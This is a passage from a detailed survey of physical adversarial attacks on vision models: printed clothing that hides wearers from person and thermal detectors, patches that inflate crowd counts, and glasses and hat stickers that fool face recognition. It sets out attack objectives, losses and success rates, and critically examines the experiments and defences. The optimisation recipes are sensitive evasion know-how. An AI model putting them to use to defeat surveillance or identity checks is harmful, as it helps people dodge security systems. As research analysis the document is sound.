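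The researchers then printed ten patches as posters and took 630 photographs at 15 locations, including some without a poster. They photographed each poster at two distances and two heights. They counted a full success only if the detector drew no box on the person, and a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. Faster R-CNN lost only a little accuracy on the photographs with printed posters, although its average precision had fallen sharply in the digital test.

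One control was the YOLOv2 poster held upside down. It performed poorly despite having the same colours, shapes and contrast as the upright poster, so the detector was responding to a particular arrangement and not to loud prints in general.

Wu and colleagues made "paper dolls" to find out where the attack lost strength. These were printed photographs of people, which they dressed in small paper patches and photographed again. The dolls did only slightly better than the posters, even though the printed patches reproduced the patterns very accurately. The researchers concluded that most of the loss came from the camera's processing, limited resolution and compression.

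In the clothing test, one person wore eight different printed garments and an ordinary one at ten locations. The researchers photographed each garment from the front and back at two distances, taking 360 photographs in all. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but transferred poorly to other detectors. Larger versions of the pattern worked better than smaller ones. The posters had easily fooled another detector, FCOS, but it was quite robust against the clothes. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a shirt looks more like the clothing in FCOS's training images than a poster does.

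Wu and colleagues also tried thin plate splines, but these made the pattern less effective on both posters and shirts, which contradicts the result from Xu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues believe that the warping made the optimisation too difficult, since the same pattern also did worse in digital tests. Another possible reason is that they applied random crumpling, whereas Xu and colleagues measured the wrinkles of a real shirt on a walking person. If so, warping helps only when it resembles real wrinkles.

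### From a chest patch to a whole outfit

In the sweatshirt test, repeating and mirroring the patch to cover the whole garment did not make it less effective, even though the researchers had not designed it for that. This pointed to full-garment patterns as the next step, since a repeating print leaves some of the pattern in view from any side, even when the wearer turns and a single chest print would be hidden.

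AdvTexture, a method from 2022, builds the repetition into the training. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program treats the patch as if its right edge joined its left and its top joined its bottom. In each round it cuts out a piece at a random position, so the pattern has to work wherever the cloth is cut. The finished patch is repeated across a roll of cloth.

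AdvCaT, from 2023, dresses a three-dimensional computer model of a person in the pattern, instead of pasting the pattern onto photographs of people as earlier methods did. It renders the model from many angles and pastes the resulting images onto photographs of real places. Because every step of the rendering is differentiable, the detector's errors can guide changes to any part of the outfit, including the back and sides. The pattern consists of blobs in a few colours and resembles ordinary military camouflage.

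*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from covering more of the body. It tested several older patterns against YOLOv5 on a rendered person, first as a single patch and then repeated over the whole outfit. The patch by Thys and colleagues succeeded 12.6% of the time on its own, no better than a randomly generated camouflage at 12.8%, but 62.1% of the time when repeated over the outfit. AdvTexture rose from 39.1% to 96.9%, and AdvReal, a patch method from 2026, from 72.5% to 97.2%. Coverage evidently matters a great deal, though the random camouflage also covered the whole outfit and had almost no effect.

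Wang and colleagues built camouflage from 76 small tiles. The program adjusts the shapes inside each tile and learns which tile to put in each cell of a grid. The choice of tile is discrete and has no gradient, so the program calculates one from a set of probabilities, one for each tile, while the image shows only the chosen tile. Further penalties keep neighbouring tiles from clashing at the edges and stop the program from using the same few tiles everywhere.

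The outfit had a success rate of 97.5%, against 73.6% for AdvCaT. AdvReal reached 97.2% as a repeated print, so the difference between it and the outfit is within the variation between runs. The outfit's main advantage is that it looks like camouflage but works about as well as patterns that don't look like camouflage.

The rendered outfit succeeded more than 95% of the time from the front, back and sides, while AdvCaT's success rate ranged from 19.6% to 77.0% depending on the angle. The new camouflage's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m. In the physical test, the researchers filmed people in the new camouflage, in AdvCaT clothing and in ordinary camouflage. The new camouflage succeeded more than 90% of the time at most angles, AdvCaT's success rate again varied widely, and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text does not state how many people wore the clothes.

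### What counts as hidden

The older patterns do much worse in *VFACamou*, a paper on camouflage for evading drones. Its digital tests vary the posture of the rendered people as well as the viewpoint. The patch by Thys and colleagues, even as a repeated print, hid the figure from Faster R-CNN only 2.7% of the time. The *AdvTiles* test used different detectors and postures, so neither 2.7% nor 62.1% measures the patch's strength in general.

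Success also depends on how closely a box has to fit before it counts as a detection. The same study evaluated AdvTexture against Faster R-CNN at several values of IoU, the measure of overlap between the detector's box and the true one:

| Overlap required for a detection | AdvTexture | The new camouflage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.12% | 93.10% |
| 0.1 | 12.08% | 93.02% |
| 0.3 | 37.22% | 93.34% |
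| 0.5 | 62.20% | 93.18% |

AdvTexture hid the person in 8% of images under the strictest definition of success, and appeared to do so in 62% when a box needed an overlap of 0.5 to count as a detection. In the 54% of images that make up the difference, the detector still drew a box on the person, but it fit badly. A guard watching a screen would see that box, and it would set off an alarm that counts any detection. Many clothing studies use the 0.5 threshold, including those on defences and thermal cameras below, so some of their successes may also be badly fitting boxes.

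The new camouflage did not have this problem because its loss, the quantity the program reduces, is the largest overlap between the true box and any "person" box above the confidence threshold. For the physical test, a drone filmed one person outdoors in changing postures, wearing a long-sleeved shirt and trousers with the pattern. The researchers ran the video through five detectors, the newest of which was YOLOv8, but they report no comparison garment.

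### One outfit against nine defences

Several research groups have tried to protect detectors from patches. Some defences look for a suspicious region and blank it out before the image reaches the detector. Others limit unusually strong signals inside the network, train the detector on altered images, or put a specially computed frame around every image. Zhang and colleagues suspected that these methods had done well only because researchers had tested them on small patches.

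The researchers first examined feature norm clipping, a defence that caps the strength of the network's internal signals. With a patch of the usual size, whose side is one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3% without the defence and at least 53% with it. They then enlarged the patch step by step and computed it against the defended detector. Once the patch's sides were 1.5 times their usual length, the defence no longer made a significant difference.

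A person carrying a board of that size is conspicuous, but clothes cover even more of the body. The researchers computed a texture for a shirt and trousers with the 3D method from AdvCaT, without requiring it to look like camouflage. They also shifted the texture by a small random amount in each round, because a printed pattern never falls in exactly the same place on a real body as on the 3D body model.

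An outfit computed for the undefended detector did not get past every defence. Adversarial training, in which the detector learns from deliberately altered images, cut its success rate to about 5%. The researchers therefore computed a new texture against three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the undefended one, one with adversarial training and one with feature norm clipping. They printed both textures, had them tailored and filmed them:

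| Defence on Faster R-CNN | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for three versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| Filter for busy regions (IDBD) | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Defensive frame (UDF) | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Smoothing of sharp contrasts (LGS) | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Repainting of busy regions (Jedi) | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| Filter for unusual features (APE) | 92.19% | 94.53% |
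| Patch removal (SAC) | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Patch detection (NAPGuard) | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Feature norm clipping (FNC) | 95.31% | 98.44% |

The abstract gives 96.06% for the undefended detector, while the results give 96.09%. Two defences, SAC and NAPGuard, scored exactly the same as no defence. Both rely on a model trained to detect adversarial patches, which apparently never flagged the clothes.

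The researchers used only two of the nine defences to compute the second outfit, so its pattern did transfer to defences it was not made for. However, the experiment did not test transfer to another detector, because all nine defences protected the same Faster R-CNN, whose internals the researchers knew. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the defences but only weak evidence that the clothes would work on a camera with an unknown detector.

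Two wearers, aged 22 to 28 and between 178 and 188 cm tall, turned in circles 4 m from the camera. A university ethics committee had approved the procedure. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that each was calculated from 128 frames. The digital tests included a random texture as a control, which barely affected the undefended detector. The physical results include no ordinary or randomly patterned clothes for comparison.

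Seen from the front, the second outfit succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The defences did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was in view. Most also did better at longer distances, though none brought the success rate below 20%.

### Clothing for thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat, so a colour print has little effect on it. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead fixed 36 squares of aerogel, a very light insulating material, to the inside of a thin sun-protection coat. Each square is 6 cm wide and blocks body heat, so it appears as a black patch in the thermal image. The coat looks normal to an ordinary camera.

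The program could change only the position and angle of each square, 108 numbers in total. In digital tests against YOLOv9, six squares gave a success rate of 22%, 36 gave 86% and 60 gave 84%, so more insulation is not always better. An earlier study by members of the same team found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, presumably because a dark area shaped like a person is still easy to recognise as a person.

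For the physical test, eight volunteers turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 m from a thermal camera. Each wore three versions of the coat at the same position, which gave 6,000 images from 100 videos:

| Coat | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| 36 squares in random positions | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| 36 squares in computed positions | 80.11% | 76.85% |

This is the best-controlled of the clothing tests. The random coat has the same material, weight and number of squares as the adversarial one, so the arrangement alone accounts for a difference of about 54 percentage points both indoors and outdoors. Hot weather limits the coat because, above about 30 °C, the squares become nearly as warm as the body and the pattern fades from the thermal image.

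### Clothing for combined cameras

Some systems combine a visible image and a thermal image of the same scene. Clothing that defeats only one of them may leave its wearer in plain view of the other. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, divided a shirt and trousers into squares of 25 mm. Each square is either printed fabric, which can have any colour but shows body heat, or aluminium film, which has a fixed colour but looks different to the thermal camera:

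appearance of square i = pᵢ × (printed colour, body heat) + (1 − pᵢ) × (film colour, film heat)

The switch pᵢ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. It makes the pattern hard to optimise, because a switch has no gradient and a square's colour matters only if the square is fabric. In each round, the program picks 70% of the squares at random, sets their switches to 0 or 1 and adjusts their colours. For the other 30%, it freezes the colours and lets the switches take values between 0 and 1. In digital tests against the visible-light YOLOv11, the pattern's success rate was 98.8% with this method and 48.2% without it.

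Five volunteers wore the clothes in front of an iPhone 13 Pro and a thermal camera, indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 m and from all sides. The researchers recorded 116 videos and took 5,220 pairs of images from them. They tested three detectors that combine the two images at different stages, along with separate YOLOv11 detectors for visible and thermal images. Averaged over the five, the results were:

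| Clothing | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 14.2% |
| Random pattern of fabric and film | 6.4% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial | 99.6% | 71.0% |

An earlier hand-held patch for combined cameras reached 27.5% in the physical test. The detectors also missed people in ordinary clothes in about one image in seven, which almost never happened in the digital test, so some of the 71.0% must be misses that would have occurred anyway. The random pattern did no better than ordinary clothes on camera, so the rest comes from the computed design, not from the shiny film itself.

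How well a pattern transferred to other detectors again depended on which detectors the researchers had used to compute it. In digital tests, a pattern computed against only one of the combined detectors succeeded every time against that detector but 0.4% of the time against YOLOv11. A pattern computed against all of them succeeded 76% to 99% of the time against four detectors not used to compute it.

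### Older and newer detectors

The best-known figures for the T-shirt and the sweatshirt come from tests on YOLOv2, from 2017, and the nine-defence experiment used Faster R-CNN, from 2015. Later physical tests used newer detectors, both from 2024. The thermal coat was tested on YOLOv9 and the visible-thermal clothes on YOLOv11. Of the five targets, YOLOv11 was the hardest for those clothes to fool, with physical success rates of 61.2% on visible images and 64.4% on thermal ones, compared with 73.5% to 79.2% for the combined detectors.

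Wang and colleagues used the most recent detectors in their digital tests, including YOLOv13, from 2025, and YOLO26, from 2026. They also tested two detectors based on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Camouflage computed for YOLOv8 succeeded 63.2% of the time against YOLO26 and 97.2% against the older FCOS. Newer detectors are evidently still vulnerable, at least when a computer renders both the clothes and the wearer.

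None of these studies reports a test on a vision-language model, which takes an image and a question as input and answers in text. Such a model need not draw boxes or apply a detection threshold, so the losses in this section do not directly apply to it. A camera system could use one to check for people in frames where a detector finds nobody. These experiments do not show whether adversarial clothes would also fool that check.

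## Patches that corrupt a crowd count

A garment that hides its wearer from a person detector lowers a count of detection boxes by one. Some crowd-counting models sum a density map instead of counting boxes, and one patch in view of the camera can change their count by dozens or even hundreds. The patch can be a poster on a wall, so nobody has to wear it or stay near it.

Suppose three people stand on the left of a hall, and somebody has stuck a patch on the bare wall at the lower right. In this invented example, the density map has only 16 cells:

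| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.1, 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 |
| Row 3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.1, 0.5, 1.9, 2.6 |
| Row 4 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0, 1.4, 2.5 |
| Count | 3.0 | 12.0 |

Each value in the map depends on an area of the image larger than its own cell, so a small patch can alter several cells around it. Here it alters six, and the model counts 12 people instead of 3. A patch in the same spot designed to reduce all six cells to zero would lower the count by only 0.7, because hardly anyone stands nearby.

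In digital tests, too, patches could add far more error when designed to raise the count than when designed to lower it. In *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) computed both kinds of patch for six density-map models. They pasted the patches onto pictures from ShanghaiTech, a standard collection of crowd photographs, and measured the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference between the model's count and the true one. The test pictures in Part A show 433 people on average (Hasan and Peng, 2026, *CrowdCC*). On these pictures, one patch designed to raise the count increased a model's MAE from 61.8 to 1,090.9. No patch designed to lower the count added more than 38 to any model's MAE.

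Those patches covered 0.83% of the picture, so they probably could not affect how most of the crowd was counted. Attacks that alter the whole picture can remove far more people. Anisha, Wang and Chellappan (2026), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, removed half the crowd from one model's count on average, but they did it by changing pixels all over the image, which nobody can do to a real crowd with a printed pattern. An attacker might instead tamper with the training data so that a chosen pattern later changes the count. In *Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022), small patches did not work for this either, and the pattern had to fill the background.

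### How a patch raises the count

Wu, Zou and colleagues, who are not the team that made the invisibility cloak, developed the first adversarial patch for crowd counting in *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting* (2021). They set a target density map with ten times the true density everywhere, and adjusted the patch until the model's output was as close to that target as possible. Liu and colleagues point out a weakness in this method. The target is still zero where nobody stands, so the patch is not trained to make the model count people on an empty floor.

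Liu and colleagues set no target and simply push the count as high as it will go. Their patch maximises

Σ Wᵢⱼ fᵢⱼ + λ Σ Sᵢⱼ, where Wᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(Iᵢⱼ − fᵢⱼ))

Here fᵢⱼ is the model's predicted density at one position in the map, and Iᵢⱼ is the true density there. The weight Wᵢⱼ is larger where the model predicts too few people. For example, it is 0.65 when the true density is 0.8 and the prediction is 0.2, and 0.35 when the two values are swapped. This weighting is meant to make the patch work at head sizes that this model handles badly but another might handle well. Sᵢⱼ measures how strongly the image features at that position influence the total count, so the second sum draws that influence towards the patch. The researchers set the second sum's weight, λ, to 0.01.

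The next table gives the MAE on Part A when both teams' patches, each computed on a model called CSRNet, were pasted into the pictures:

| Model tested | No patch | Patch by Wu and colleagues | Patch by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 67.0 | 312.5 | 568.4 |
| BL | 61.8 | 250.8 | 388.1 |
| DM-Count | 58.2 | 131.1 | 249.1 |
| CAN | 59.9 | 71.3 | 212.5 |
| MCNN | 108.0 | 124.6 | 147.0 |
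| SASNet | 52.8 | 53.7 | 56.3 |

The newer patch transfers better, mostly because it maximises the sum of the density map. Doing only that, without the weights or the second term, already gave an MAE of 239.4 on DM-Count, so the two refinements added only about 10. Neither patch had much effect on SASNet. That model and MCNN process the image in several parallel branches, while the other four models use a single branch. Liu and colleagues found that patches hardly transfer between the two designs.

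For almost all the models, the best transferred patch added more than 100 people to the count in 80% of the pictures. In their survey, Wei and colleagues wrongly describe this as an overestimate of "up to 100". They also present the method as an attack on real-world systems, although this result comes from a digital test.

### The test with 110 photographs

For their physical test, Liu and colleagues printed a patch computed on CSRNet and took 110 photographs of it with an iPhone 11 in places such as schools, cafes and subway stations. They held the patch up or stuck it in place as a flag or poster. The prints were 5 to 40 cm across, and some were shaped like a cat, a bird or a plane. The camera was 1 to 5 m away, sometimes at an unusual angle or in poor light. Some scenes were empty and others were very crowded. The researchers state that they sought the consent of the people they photographed.

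The researchers then ran the photographs through DM-Count, which they had not used to compute the patch, and reported an MAE of 135.4. In their digital tests without a patch, DM-Count had an MAE of 58.2 on Part A and 7.3 on Part B, which shows smaller crowds in the streets of Shanghai. The error on the photographs is well above both, but the photographs come from neither collection, and the main text gives no error for the same scenes without the patch or with an ordinary poster.

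Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 135.4 comes from the patch. Almost all of an error that size would be due to the patch in a photograph of an empty room, but a good part of it might have occurred anyway in a packed station at dusk. Counting models make large errors in poor conditions even when nobody attacks them. Hasan and Peng found that blurring the distant part of a picture nearly doubled the error, averaged over their 26 models and four collections. Inserting objects that resemble crowds did less harm than blurring.

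The effect also varied widely between photographs. The researchers report a root mean square error of 178.9, which, with the MAE, implies a standard deviation of about 117 in the absolute errors. They do not break the results down by distance, print size or light, so a reader cannot tell in which conditions the patch worked best. The distances were also short, and a 40 cm print fills far more of the picture at 1 m than it would for a camera mounted high above a square.

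### The shopping-mall test

Wu and colleagues printed a patch, placed it in a large shopping mall and took a group of photographs, which they ran through five counting models. They measured the result as an error rate:

error rate = |y − ỹ| / y × 100%

Here y is the model's count without the patch, and ỹ is its count with the patch. The last column below shows what each rate would mean for a model that normally counts 20 people in the scene.

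| Model | Error rate | Direction | Count instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 982.9% | too high | 217 |
| CSRNet | 526.2% | too high | 125 |
| DA-Net | 252.2% | too high | 70 |
| MCNN | 100% | too low | 0 |
| CMTL | 76.9% | too low | 5 |

For a crowd of 20, an error rate of 100% could mean a count of 0 or of 40. Wu and colleagues report that MCNN and CMTL gave counts close to zero, so MCNN's 100% error means that it missed the whole crowd. Its error rate is still the second lowest of the five, because an overcount can produce an error above 100% and an undercount can't.

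The formula also compares the model's count with the patch to its count without the patch, not to the number of people present. If a model normally counts 40 people where there are 20, and the patch lowers its count to 20, the error rate is 50% even though the count is now correct.

The target density was ten times the true one, which is an error rate of 900% for a model that normally counts correctly. CAN came close to that, but MCNN and CMTL undercounted. Wu and colleagues still consider these two attacks successful because the error rates are high. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to make the count useless. Someone who wanted a small rally to look large, or a large one to look small, could not rely on this patch without knowing which model processes the camera's images.

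The researchers call their physical tests "somewhat weak", because they designed the patch mainly for digital images. They give one error rate per model and do not state how many photographs they took. The main text does not report a comparison with an ordinary poster in the mall.

### Why some counts rise and others fall

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the five models' results to physical conditions such as light, size and location. But all five models processed the same scene, so these conditions can explain the difference only if the models respond to them differently.

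The same patch probably affects different crowd-counting models differently. Liu and colleagues show that each model works best at certain head sizes, depending on how large an area of the image its filters cover. A print could therefore resemble a cluster of heads at the scale that suits one model and clutter at the scale that suits another. Even without a patch, a model can count too many people or too few. *Redesigned Skip-Network for Crowd Counting with Dilated Convolution and Backward Connection* reports that a density-map model overcounted where other objects looked like people and undercounted where darkness or mist obscured people.

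The way the patch was computed may matter even more. For their digital black-box tests, Wu and colleagues computed a patch on CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net together and held out MCNN and CMTL as unknown targets. In the mall, the first three models overcounted and the other two undercounted. Wu and colleagues do not specify which patch they printed, but if it was this one, it raised the count of every model it was made for, and its effect on the other two was accidental. It is unclear how a patch covering less than 6% of the image brought a count down to nearly zero when the patches Liu and colleagues designed for that purpose had so little effect.

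### Physical tests since 2024

No physical test of a patch against a crowd-counting model appears to have been published since 2024. Anisha and colleagues, whose attack is the most recent, tested it only on digital images and leave physical attacks to future work. They also tried Liu and colleagues' patch method on FIDTM, a newer density-map model, and the model's MAE rose only from 28.1 to 32.7. Their own attack, which changes the whole image, raised the MAE to about 260. FIDTM is therefore far from robust in general, but a patch that worked on 2021 models may do little against later ones.

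The physical experiments closest to an attack on crowd counting targeted tracking software and pedestrian detectors. In *PapMOT* (2025), which studied attacks on software that tracks several people at once, one of two pedestrians wore a printed patch. The researchers judged the results by eye and found that the patch generally had to face the camera to within 15 degrees. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, volunteers wore patches to hide themselves from a detector, which can lower a count by at most the number of wearers.

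### What the certified defence guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematically proven limit on what an attack can do. Wu and colleagues proposed one for crowd counting, called randomised ablation. It keeps 45 randomly chosen pixels of an image and replaces the others with an average colour. The counting model trains on these images, with a new random choice of pixels each time.

If none of the 45 pixels falls on the patch, the clean image and the patched image become identical after this step, and the model must give the same density map for both. For a patch of n pixels in an image of d pixels, of which k remain, the probability of this is

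P = C(d − n, k) / C(d, k) ≈ (1 − n/d)ᵏ

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d. A patch of 81 × 81 pixels covers 0.92% of an image of 1,024 × 700. With k = 45, P is about 0.9908⁴⁵, or 0.66. For a patch of 163 × 163 pixels it is only 0.18.

This guarantee is weaker than the word "certified" suggests. It gives the chance that a random sample misses the patch, but sets no limit on the count when the sample includes even one pixel of it. P is a lower bound on the chance that the highest peaks of the two density maps coincide, not an upper bound as Wu and colleagues call it, because the peaks may also coincide when the sample includes a patch pixel. The proof also covers only images reduced to 45 pixels. The researchers describe that reduction as part of training, and a camera system that later feeds whole images to the retrained model would have no guarantee.

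In digital tests, retraining helped somewhat. The largest patch gave CSRNet an MAE of 463.5 before retraining and 341.5 afterwards, while its error on clean pictures rose from 68.2 to 75.3. Liu and colleagues then computed their stronger patches directly against the retrained models:

| Model | MAE without the defence | MAE with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| MCNN | 908.7 | 249.1 |
| BL | 1,090.9 | 328.4 |
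| DM-Count | 751.3 | 386.5 |
| CSRNet | 568.4 | 621.3 |
| CAN | 513.3 | 699.6 |

The defence greatly reduced the error of three models, but the other two did worse with it than without.

A later method by the mall study's first author does limit the count itself. In *Bound Tightening Network for Robust Crowd Counting*, Wu (2024) assumes that an attacker may change every pixel slightly and calculates the range of values that each layer of the network could then produce. For example, if a layer computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and b between 0.29 and 0.31, the result must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this through all the layers gives a lowest and a highest possible count for the picture. Wu trains the model to keep both close to the true count.

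On Part A, the resulting model has an MAE of 120.6 on clean pictures. If no colour value changes by more than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, its average error cannot exceed 157.2. The same calculation for an ordinarily trained model gives a limit of 2,967.5, which is too high to be useful. With changes of up to 5, the limit for the new model is 326.6, about three quarters of the average crowd. A printed patch can change the pixels it covers by far more than 5, so these limits do not apply to it.

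## Eyeglass frames, hats, masks and make-up against face recognition

A person detector labels everyone "person", but face recognition relies on differences between faces, so the same kind of adversarial glasses may work for one wearer and fail for another. An average over several wearers can hide such a failure, so individual results matter more here than for shirts or posters.

### The glasses of 2016

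Sharif and colleagues needed networks trained to recognise the people who would wear their glasses, because a network not trained on the wearer would misidentify them even without the glasses. They built two by training new final layers for a published network that recognised 2,622 celebrities, using about 40 photographs of each person the new networks had to recognise. The smaller network recognised ten people, five of them from the researchers' laboratory. The larger one recognised 143 people, of whom three were researchers and 140 were celebrities. The attacks on both networks were white-box.

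The network gives each person it knows a score. The loss for person c is

loss(c) = −log( e^s(c) / Σₖ e^s(k) )

where s(c) is the score for person c and the sum runs over everyone the network knows. The fraction is the probability that the image shows person c, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to 1. Impersonation minimises loss(target), and dodging maximises loss(wearer).

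Here is an invented network that knows only three people:

| | Probability of wearer | Probability of target | Probability of third person | Wearer's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frames | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
| Frames A | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| Frames B | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 2.17 | 0.17 |

For dodging, the program would select frames A because they give the wearer the larger loss. It does not matter that the network now identifies the wearer as the third person. For impersonation, it would select frames B, which bring the target's loss close to zero.

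The frames had thick rims and covered about 6.5% of the 50,176-pixel face image. In each round, the program moved them by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees, since real glasses never sit in exactly the same place. It also penalised abrupt colour changes and unprintable colours. The researchers printed the frames on glossy paper for about $0.22, cut them out and fixed them to a real pair of glasses.

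### Three wearers, six impersonations

The paper's first three authors wore the glasses. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. Each took part in five sessions of 30 to 50 images. The first session, without glasses, provided the photographs used to compute the patterns. In the other four, they tested dodging and impersonation against each network. Both networks had identified all three people correctly in every image taken without glasses.

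The last column below counts an impersonation only if the target's probability exceeded a threshold, 0.85 for the small network and 0.90 for the large one:

| Wearer | Network | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 10 people | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| First author | 143 people | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
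| Second author | 10 people | 97.22% | the first author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| Second author | 143 people | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Third author | 10 people | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Third author | 143 people | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked for everyone, but impersonation worked either very well or hardly at all, depending on the wearer and the target. None of the six pairs had a success rate close to the 68% average. The researchers had picked the targets at random, and they suspect that some people are particularly hard for some wearers to impersonate. Sex and apparent ethnicity do not explain the pattern. The third author, a white man of 41, was recognized as Milla Jovovich in most images, and the second author, a South Asian woman of 24, was recognized as a Middle Eastern man of the same age.

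The researchers suggest that a success rate of one in six could be enough to open a door that allows unlimited attempts. But for the two pairs with that rate, it fell to zero when a threshold was applied, and the thresholds were not especially strict. At 0.85, the small network still accepted 92% of genuine images, but none of those in which the first author tried to pass as Clive Owen.

The first author's 80% success rate at dodging came from larger frames. In the normal frames, he did not dodge the small network in any image. He was the only person who wore glasses in its training photographs, and the researchers suspect that the network had come to associate glasses with him. If so, the printed frames disguised part of his face but also added a feature that the network used to identify him. The researchers enlarged the frames until they covered 10% of the image, which made them more conspicuous,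 and also used this size for his impersonation of Clive Owen. He needed only the normal frames against the network of 143 people, perhaps because some of the celebrities also wore glasses. The researchers did not photograph him in ordinary glasses to test whether the small network associated glasses with him.

### Frames that look like real glasses

The 2016 frames had gaudy patterns. In a follow-up, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a neural network, the generator, to produce designs that would pass for ordinary eyewear. They prepared 16,680 images of real frame designs and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell these from the generator's output. Each update to the generator combines two directions of change:

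update = κ × (towards looking real) + (1 − κ) × (towards fooling face recognition)

The researchers set κ to 0.25, which gives three quarters of the weight to fooling the recognition network. They then asked 301 people online to judge whether designs were real. Participants judged 61% of the real designs to be real, compared with 45% of the generated designs from the physical tests and 34% of those made with the 2016 method.

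The team also trained four new recognition networks, adding copies of the training photographs with ordinary glasses pasted on so that glasses alone would not make a network fail. In digital images, ordinary glasses still led to a wrong name 3% to 22% of the time, depending on the network, a baseline that the 2016 study lacked.

The same three researchers wore the new frames while moving their heads up and down, left and right, and in a circle. They also repeated the test with frames made by the 2016 method. These are the averages over the four networks, calculated from the individual results:

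| Wearer | Dodging, 2016 method | Dodging, generated frames | Impersonation, 2016 method | Impersonation, generated frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 9.0% | 94.8% | 0% | 69.3% |
| Second author | 95.3% | 99.0% | 42.5% | 63.5% |
| Third author | 95.5% | 98.5% | 49.5% | 70.0% |

The paper reports that average dodging success rose from 67% to 97%. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first author, the man who had needed larger frames in 2016. For the other two wearers, the old method already worked about 95% of the time. His difficulty is harder to explain this time, because everyone's training photographs now included copies with glasses. With only three wearers, one unusual face can decide a comparison between two methods.

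The impersonation averages for the generated frames are inflated because they leave out abandoned targets. When an impersonation failed, usually because the printer could not reproduce extreme colours in the design, the researchers randomly chose another target. They went through 22 targets to obtain 12 results. An attacker who wants to unlock a particular person's phone cannot switch targets. Counting each abandoned target as zero would lower the average from 68% to 37%.

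Changes in light weakened the attacks less. When a lamp varied the room's brightness from that of a dim corridor to that of a shop, dodging succeeded 96% of the time and impersonation 61%. When the researchers left out the step in which the program allowed for the light, the first author's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Turning the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against two of the networks.

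The four networks used two designs, VGG and OpenFace. Images that dodged a VGG network also dodged the corresponding OpenFace network 44% to 52% of the time, but only 20% to 28% transferred in the other direction. Part of the 44% to 52% is not due to the pattern, because ordinary glasses misled the OpenFace networks in 14% to 22% of digital images.

### A sticker on a hat

Glasses require careful cutting. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, used a rectangular paper sticker on the front of a knitted hat instead. Their target was ArcFace, a widely used public face recognition model that compares feature vectors by cosine similarity:

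similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. The program bends a digital sticker into a parabola, tilts it to follow the hat and pastes it onto the wearer's photograph. It then adjusts the sticker's pattern to lower the similarity between the photograph's vector and the wearer's stored vector.

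The sticker worked better the lower it sat, so the wearers pulled their hats down to their eyes. The finished patterns looked rather like raised eyebrows. Komkov and Petiushko cite research on human vision that ranks eyebrows as the most important feature for recognising a face.

Ten people aged 5 to 36, four female and six male, each wore a sticker computed for them. The test used one photograph of each person, taken from the front in even light. Komkov and Petiushko report similarities instead of a success rate, because a success rate would depend on the system's threshold. For ArcFace, that threshold can be anywhere from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches an operator tolerates. For nine of the ten people, the similarity with the sticker was below 0.2, so ArcFace would not have matched them at any of those thresholds.

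In most cases the sticker lowered the similarity by more than 0.5 compared with the same hat without it. The two smaller drops were for the children under ten. Their similarity in the plain hat was already lower than the adults' and had less room to fall, so the sticker did not necessarily work less well on them. The comparison with a plain hat rules out the hat as the cause, but any busy pattern stuck just above the eyes might also lower the similarity.

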